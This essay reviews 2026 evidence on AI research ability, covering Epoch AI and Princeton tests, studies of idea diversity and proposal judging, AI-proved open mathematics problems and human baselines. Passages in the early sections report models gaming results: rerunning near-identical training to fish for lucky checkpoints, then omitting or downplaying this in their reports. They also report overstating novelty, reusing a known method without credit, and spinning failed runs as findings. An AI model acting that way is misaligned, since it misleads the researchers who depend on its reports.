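People ran the experiments in Si and colleagues' trial, but current models can run experiments themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 processor-hours each and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

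GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjustments for slower training and for gains due to luck. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

The lucky gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless method's score varies by a few points between runs and averages 50. The best of ten runs might score 54, which would look like progress to a reader who didn't know about the other nine. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were.

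This is a hard standard, because Epoch chose a human method already known to work. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and nobody gave a group of researchers the same task and budget. So although the two models did not match a human success, the test does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

Inventing the method was only part of the difficulty. The newer GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in its training data and partly rebuilt the human method without mentioning it. The model scored higher than the others but did not match the original result.

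Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), which republishes an article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes another test. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, one about controlling a chatbot's personality precisely and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network. A system built on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days and $3,000 of computing credit. It wrote two papers, which the original authors scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

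The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments within days, reviewed the literature convincingly and made some modest discoveries. Unlike the models in Epoch's test, it did not cheat to raise its scores. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and did not revisit it when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It finished with much of its time and computing budget unused.

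The original authors probably understood the questions better than any outside reviewer. But they may have been hard to please, because they were judging an AI's attempt at a problem they had solved in their own way. Two projects are also too few for a general verdict. Some other experts blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem.

### The kinds of idea that models propose

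Reviewers who score ideas one at a time cannot see whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the range of human and model ideas. They collected 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted the main idea of each paper and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then proposed ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

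GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas by motivation into seven kinds, including a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, a risk of failure and a lack of connection between separate areas of research. For example, suppose the earlier papers describe one way to detect faults in a network and another way to repair them. A proposal to combine the two into one system would be motivated by a lack of connection, but a proposal to find out why the detector misses certain faults would not.

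The connecting motivation accounted for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas. Similarly, combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of each model's. Two of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's sorting and largely agreed with it (0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect agreement).

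The paper's figures work out to an effective number of about 6.1 motivations out of a possible 7 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models, using the measure applied earlier to metaphors for time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most varied motivations of the models, but about 35% of its ideas would have needed a different motivation to match the human proportions.

Part of this gap may come from the task. The models received a handful of papers and were told to find gaps across them, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The human authors did not start from that list, which a language model compiled after they had published. They had also read other papers and talked to colleagues, and many had seen experiments go wrong.

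Published papers are a filtered sample of human ideas, too. Researchers abandon ideas that don't work, reviewers reject others, and authors often rewrite a paper's motivation once they know the results. The models' ideas didn't go through this process. If Chen and colleagues had collected the first thoughts of 11,683 researchers who had just read the same few abstracts, they might have found many more proposals to connect those abstracts. The study shows that models' untested proposals differ from successful human research, which is useful to anyone hoping to replace one with the other, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from imagination.

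Individual ideas can still be good when their range is narrow. GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 1% or fewer of the ideas from seven of the nine models as superficial combinations, but 14% and 21% of those from the other two, both Alibaba Qwen models. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones. These ratings come from a language model, which may favor certain kinds of ideas, but they fit the results from other creative tasks, where individual answers were often good but the answers as a group were too similar.

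These figures give limited support to the belief that models only recombine existing work. Models propose combinations much more often than published authors do, but a third to a half of the models' ideas had some other motivation. Combining separate lines of work can also be a real contribution, though it usually takes an experiment to find out whether a connection is useful.

### Choosing between proposals

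A model that can write thousands of proposals is more useful if it can also identify the ones worth pursuing. In their first study, Si and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this before using it to rank its own ideas. They converted papers submitted to a machine learning conference into proposals, then gave the model pairs in which one paper had been accepted and the other rejected. It picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Traces of the finished research in the converted text could explain some of that success. Despite the result, the researchers concluded that models were not reliable judges of ideas.

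In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) made a harder test from proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, so they could discuss disagreements and revise their scores.

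Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the one the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is within the range guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both near 50%, although they were among the strongest models on other tests.

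Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, but this figure does not come from people taking the same test. For each proposal, the team randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference set the answer, then checked which proposal had the higher score. They needed this method because different people had often read the two proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

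With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%. It was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the top score would still have reached 60% roughly half the time. The pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so one unusual proposal can affect several answers.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved similarly when it had to score each proposal separately. But no other model improved with more effort in both settings, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50% despite being newer than Fable 5. There were too few pairs to show that these two models are worse at the task, but the results give no sign that this kind of judgement improves along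 with other abilities.

Models did especially badly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. They tended to choose the proposal that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the human estimate. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from a tendency to favor direct answers, which suits an assistant, rather than from a lack of knowledge about the research.

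The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. Nobody has carried out the proposals, and in Si and colleagues' trial, experts' opinions of written ideas were a poor guide to how the ideas turned out when carried out. A model could in principle disagree with the researchers and make better choices. Nothing in the test results suggests that one did, but only a trial of the proposals could show it.

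A small difference in judgement matters more when a system has many ideas to choose from. Suppose it writes 32 proposals, one of them clearly the best, and compares them in pairs in a five-round knockout. A judge who is right about 60% of pairs will pick the best proposal about 8% of the time, compared with about 27% for a judge who is right about 77% of pairs and 3% for a random draw.

Choosing a research question may be harder for models than designing a study to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses that found AI better than human experts at directing its own experiments, so how AI compares with people depends on which part of research judgement a test measures.

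### Work that a research group would accept

Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, which combines proposing, carrying out and choosing ideas. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would send back an employee's work if it met only two thirds of the requirements, and someone would still have to find and correct the models' mistakes.

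The average also does not show which requirements the models met. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This is more serious than a missing detail because a researcher who made the same mistake might publish a false result.

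AI models can also fail to pick up a pattern from examples. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the models' weaker areas, even though leading models had nearly perfect scores on ARC's grid puzzles that autumn. A grid puzzle has one correct answer and a rule that fits in a sentence, whereas a house style depends on many small choices, including what to leave out, that the examples don't explain.

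Epoch published another round in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two models score nearly the same on Epoch's index of general ability. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects from a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

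In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stay with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The Princeton team's system similarly settled on a hypothesis too early. Epoch's tasks follow one organisation's standards, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would reject. But Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and they know what a good result looks like in their own jobs.

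Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This could help explain why they stayed with their first attempts, since a model that rates its own draft as the best would be less likely to start again. This preference would also weaken any system in which a model writes many ideas and then selects from them, especially if people wrote some of the candidates.

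The cause of this preference is unclear. Extra detail largely explained why ChatGPT-4o overrated its own unusual uses for objects, and longer or more polished text could have the same effect in research. A model also assigns a high probability to its own wording, and may rate text more highly for that reason. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a model judge human work rewritten in its own style, much as Si and colleagues rewrote ideas to hide their source from reviewers. Mathematical proofs raise fewer of these problems because a computer can check them without relying on the model's judgment.

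## Solving open problems in mathematics

An open problem in mathematics is a question with no published answer. A model cannot solve one by reproducing a known answer, so open problems are a good test of whether models only recombine their training data.

A small flaw in this test is that a problem listed as open may already have been solved. The best-known list of open problems collects questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the list being updated. A model that finds such a solution has searched the literature well but has discovered nothing new. This is a real possibility for obscure questions but unlikely for the most famous ones, which specialists have watched for decades.

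### The results of 2026

Before the wave of results began, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to name the hardest problem AI could solve. He said a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

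On 6 October, OpenAI released about 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced. Also in November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. P versus NP itself, which asks whether every problem with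 easily checked answers is also easy to solve, is still open.

OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it was given. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it was given about 4,000 major problems, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9%. Of those results, 63% settle the whole problem and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had published ten results in August without saying how many problems it had tried, and Willison (2026) complained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that nobody knew how many others the company had spent money on without success.

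The 9% is hard to compare with a human success rate because the list of 4,000 problems excludes any that people had already solved. Nobody has reported how the same model would do on the problems that mathematicians solved in, say, 2024, with their solutions kept out of its training data. It might well fail on some of those problems.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which is like planning a dinner under a long list of conditions. Each condition involves three guests, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away", and at least one of its parts has to be true. The problem is to determine whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Checking a proposed list is easy, but n guests allow 2^n different lists, or about 10^30 for 100 guests.

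A program doesn't have to try every list. Each condition rules out one of the eight ways to settle its three guests, so the program can try the other seven, work out the consequences and move on to another condition. This takes at most about 7^(n/3) steps, which is the same as 2^(0.94n). Better methods have lowered the 0.94. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that this number has a floor: for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

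2^(c · n)

steps on the hardest cases.

Researchers had no proof of this, but many had tried and failed to find a faster method. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, gives the same kind of reason in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) for believing several related conjectures. He wrote the passage two years before the refutation and warned that failed attempts are not mathematical evidence.

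OpenAI's algorithm, ignoring a much smaller factor, takes about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. What multiplies n is no longer a fixed number. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any floor that the hypothesis could set. It shrinks very slowly, though. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the multiplier is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.5 when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

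The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the guests and conditions of the example). No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that working 3-SAT programs already use.

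Its importance is theoretical. Many researchers had proved that if the hypothesis is true, other problems are also hard, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer show that these problems are hard.

### From searching to counting

Both companies' algorithms count the solutions instead of looking for one. Counting is harder in general, but it turns the search into arithmetic. For a given guest list, each condition gets a score of 1 if the list satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the scores is 1 only if the list satisfies every condition, so adding up the products for all 2^n lists gives the number of solutions.

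Doing that sum term by term would save nothing. But sums of products can often be regrouped, as in school algebra:

ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d)

The left side takes four multiplications and the right side takes one. If 40 guests fall into two groups of 20 and no condition involves both groups, a program can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two totals. It then handles about two million terms instead of a trillion. Hard cases of 3-SAT do not separate this cleanly, and the difficulty is to find a way of grouping the terms that still reduces the computation.

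The bibliography of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) suggests that its algorithm draws on several areas that study such savings. The 92 references include work on tensor rank, which measures how few multiplications a large sum of products needs, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would expect in a paper about 3-SAT.

People soon simplified the argument. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, giving up some speed for clarity. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) described an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. If an elementary refutation exists, people could perhaps have found it at any time since 1999. Few may have looked hard, because most specialists thought no refutation existed.

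### How much people contributed

Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output (roughly ten million words) and no human input. The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's web page labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says that people understand "some parts" of it.

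According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced almost all of its 372 results, each from a single prompt. But a prompt can include a hint about which technique to try, which might save a model most of the work. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

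The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a different arrangement in a November 2026 paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network. If cables between three towns would cost 1, 2 and 3 million, the cheapest network uses the first two. The paper gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades.

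All three authors are human, but they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, quotes them in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The authors describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. For 3-SAT, outside specialists did much of that work after the companies had announced the result. In both cases a model supplied the central idea, so the names on a paper no longer reliably show where its ideas came from.

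People also posed these questions and wrote the literature that the models learned from, though any young mathematician who solves a famous problem depends on other people in the same way.

### Why mathematics suits language models

Many mathematical answers are much easier to check than to find. Epoch AI has collected open problems for which a short computer program can check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 668 rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A small one has four rows:

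| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in the large grid almost instantly, but it could never try all 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid in.

Proofs written in prose are hard to check, and one mistake can invalidate a hundred-page proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, solves much of this problem because a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Models can now translate their own arguments into Lean. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

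Failed attempts matter little when a checker can reliably tell whether a proof is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try, 300 independent tries will include at least one success about 95% of the time, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones, and models are poor at choosing between research proposals that cannot be checked. The checker can also replace human raters in post-training.

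But a checker can't find a proof. If a proof takes 100 steps with ten reasonable choices at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences, and no computer could find the right one by luck. The model has to make good choices most of the time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, which is far too little for brute force.

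Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly wrote "two odd numbers" in the code, a model could prove that statement at once, but it would not have proved the conjecture. Szeider compared the Lean version of OpenAI's 3-SAT proof with the intended result and found that it expresses the result correctly, with a slightly slower running time that still refutes the hypothesis.

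Readers can also check a correct proof without understanding why it works. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours checking every step of a difficult handwritten proof that his supervisor, Michael Sipser, had given him. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none to offer. Fortnow tells the story in response to complaints that OpenAI's papers are badly written, and points out that people's early drafts are often no better.

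Other mathematicians resent having to explain AI-generated results. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to an event where participants prompt models to solve research problems. It says AI companies leave mathematicians to verify and explain the results without pay or credit.

### Counting the solved problems

The total number of October results means little, because a famous conjecture and a technical question each count as one. djbinder's analysis, published on 2 December 2026, tries to correct for this by ranking open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

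The analysis also tests the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim, as 9 refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. A computer can sometimes find one by trying many cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case, and there are often infinitely many. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's October release is almost the same, 78 of 372 (21%), although the two sets of results overlap.

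These figures don't support the suspicion, nor do they show that people rely on counterexamples more than AI does. Even with 100 results on each side, a fifth and a quarter would be 20 and 25 counterexamples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Counting mentions has its own biases, since papers mention a problem for many reasons besides its importance. An assumption like the Exponential Time Hypothesis is mentioned whenever someone builds on it, while a deep question that only a few specialists can approach gets very few mentions. Problems with distinctive names are also presumably easier to count. Finally, one proof can settle several problems. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted a stronger version of it, so a list with both would count one idea as two solved problems.

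The count of 32 also does not measure what AI can do alone, because djbinder writes that some of the recent solutions came from AI and others from people with a lot of AI help. AI companies also have an obvious reason to aim at famous problems, which would raise the count for a list based on fame.

Other rankings use different standards. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. ProofAtlas warns that its list is not a consensus of experts. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions for its own much smaller collection, according to *About FrontierMath*. A ranking error could move some problems in or out of the top 100, but it could hardly explain a rise from at most four a year to 32 in six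 months.

### Whether the proofs only recombine old ideas

Some of the proofs reuse human ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned.

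Sauer also repeats a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. If applying a known trick in a new place isn't creative, then much of human mathematics isn't creative either. The belief that models only recombine is often true in the weak sense that new proofs contain old ideas, but it is just as true of people. The results of 2026 refute the stronger claim that recombination cannot produce anything important and new.

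These solutions are a demanding kind of combinational creativity. Boden requires a real link between the combined ideas, and in a proof that link has to hold at every step. Lean would reject a model's proof that combined octonions and dinner guests without a valid link between them.

The work on multiplying tables of numbers looks more like exploratory creativity, because it pursued an established question to its end. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch writes that the exponent stood at 2.37117 in August, which he thought too ugly to be the final answer. When OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, he expected either a further improvement or a long silence, which he put at 23 or 35 days given the current pace. Instead, OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is optimal for a standard type of calculation. The possibility of such a proof had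 never occurred to him, so the result also meets Boden's requirement of surprise.

Transformational creativity is harder to find in these results. Some 19th-century mathematicians achieved it by dropping one of Euclid's assumptions about parallel lines, which opened up new kinds of geometry. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned a belief but left the definitions of 3-SAT and of an algorithm unchanged. The companies gave their models questions that people had already posed, so the models had little need to invent a new subject. The absence of clear examples is therefore weak evidence that models can't produce them.

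Some mathematicians value that kind of invention more than proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that once he had the right definitions for one of his ideas, the rest followed almost by itself. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that theorems were always a residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands has achieved little so far, however original it is. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he expects people who absorb the new ideas to do "all sorts of new things" with them.

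*Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* (May, 2026) suggests that Google draws a much stronger conclusion, though May thinks there is more to the question. A theorem can meet Boden's definition of creativity, but it cannot persuade people who deny that any computer could be creative, and it is not evidence of whether the same model's stories or jokes are creative.

Experts also disagree about what remains out of reach. Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own", but he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and did not imagine it would be finding the proofs itself within five years. Aaronson wrote in late November 2026, after the run of AI results, that he feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

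## How the choice of people and the number of attempts decides the result

A human baseline is the set of human scores that researchers compare a model with. Those scores depend on who the people were, how much time and help they had, how hard they tried and how many answers they gave. Changing one of these can reverse a result even if the model stays the same. On the Divergent Association Task, for example, several models beat the average person, but none in the largest study beat the average score of the top half of participants.

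### Which people to compare with

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a baseline for AI systems in general. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then report what percentage of them a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

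Scoring above the median on all ten abilities is a harder test for a system than it sounds. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would pass. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum depends on a single person's score and tends to rise with sample size. The best of 1,000 people will usually outscore the best of 50, even if both groups come from the same population.

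A representative sample of adults is the wrong comparison for some purposes. A hospital considering an AI system for reading scans needs to know how the system compares with radiologists. In the meta-analysis of 28 creativity studies, AI did much better than the general public but slightly worse than participants from universities, although the studies also differed in other ways.

Some baselines are the median of a selected group. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, counts only players who completed the level. If five such players needed 10, 14, 20, 30 and 45 actions, the baseline would be 20, and a model that also took 20 actions would score 100% on that level. If the baseline were the fastest player instead, the same model would score (10/20)², or 25%.

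### Effort, time and tools

Paid volunteers may not try as hard as people whose reputation depends on the result. The ARC-AGI-3 players received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before the testers asked them to finish, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Many players evidently gave up on a game long before their time ran out, perhaps because they hoped to earn the $5 more easily on the next one. The testers left out a few sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which makes the baseline a better measure of what people can do but a less accurate record of how the paid volunteers performed.

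In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions can matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. In the main experiment, 100 people answered online. They saw some images for 80 milliseconds, which is usually too short to move the eyes, and others for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the image or after it.

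| Correct answers | Glimpse, question after | Glimpse, question first | No time limit, question after | No time limit, question first | Published human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 66.9% | 68.7% | 75.8% | 81.0% | – |
| Winoground | 66.5% | 70.0% | 81.7% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| MMVP | 65.1% | 67.4% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| V* | 48.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% | 60.6% | 99.0% |

Of the 20 models that took the same test, 13 outscored people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question, but only six outscored people who knew the question and had unlimited time.

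The published scores in the last column cover each benchmark's full set of questions in its original format, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap for V* is very large. V* asks about small details in large images, and the participants saw every image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, so they may not have been able to make out the details. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of one type were right, but no more than two in five people were right under any condition. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, setting no time limit, and letting them zoom in when the answer depends on fine detail.

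Readers can seldom check how a human baseline was made. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Nobody could repeat the tests from such descriptions, even if the tests may have been careful.

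Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, called for more rigorous comparisons between people and machines before ChatGPT existed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Under the standard, a developer who has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. A test can meet all these requirements and still be unfair, but readers would have the details they need to recognise that.

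The tools allowed in a test can change what it measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which measures how well a system searches if it can use the internet. They would give people the same tools as the system. The same question arises in medical comparisons, because doctors normally consult colleagues and reference works.

For a language model, extra time means extra computation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a small experimental model that could repeat its internal processing before answering. One question asked what was too big when someone who had put glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Testers who stopped it early would have concluded that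 it could not solve the problem.

### The best of many attempts

A company looking for a new product needs one excellent idea and can throw the rest away. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, explain that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the expected score of the best one is

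best = m + s · e(n)

where m is the average, s is the standard deviation and e(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n ideas lies. For 100 ideas, e(n) is about 2.5.

Suppose two groups both average 50, but a varied group has a standard deviation of 10 and a uniform group has one of 4.

| Number of answers | e(n) | Best from the varied group | Best from the uniform group |
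|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 89 | 65 |

The two groups have the same average, so a study that reported only averages would not show how much their best answers differ. The best of 100 answers is 15 points higher in the varied group, and the uniform group needs 10,000 answers to match the varied group's best of ten. Only about one in five billion answers from the uniform group would score 75 or higher.

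People's scores sometimes vary more than models' scores. Domanti and colleagues found that the students' average originality scores varied widely, while ChatGPT's clustered around the human average, with neither the weakest nor the strongest results. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their large study of word lists.

But those human scores come from many people. 100 lists by one person would probably vary less than lists by 100 different people, so the best of them would be less impressive. "The best human answer" usually means the best answer from a crowd, so it doesn't help someone choose between one colleague and a chatbot.

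A higher average can also make up for a smaller spread. If the uniform group averaged 65 instead of 50, its best answer out of 100 would be as good as the varied group's. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with students' ideas for products that would cost college students less than $50. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. When AI rewrote the human ideas in its own style, customers' interest hardly changed, so writing style does not explain the result.

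GPT-4's ideas were also more alike than the students'. This is compatible with its success at the top, because the diversity of ideas is different from the spread in their quality. A set of similar products can include a hit, even when a more varied set contains only mediocre ones.

### Repeated answers and the problem of choosing

Answers from one model are not independent, so generating 10,000 of them helps less than the table suggests. In Si and colleagues' first study, a model generated 4,000 research ideas per topic, but only about 200 had a similarity of 0.8 or less to every earlier idea. If a duplicate is exactly as good as the original, the expected best of 4,000 ideas from the uniform group is 61, instead of between 64 and 65 if all 4,000 were independent.

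The metaphors for time suggest that Si's threshold could have removed some distinct ideas, so the true loss may be smaller. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the range of products covered continued to widen as the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, almost reaching the human level. Combining models from different companies also helped.

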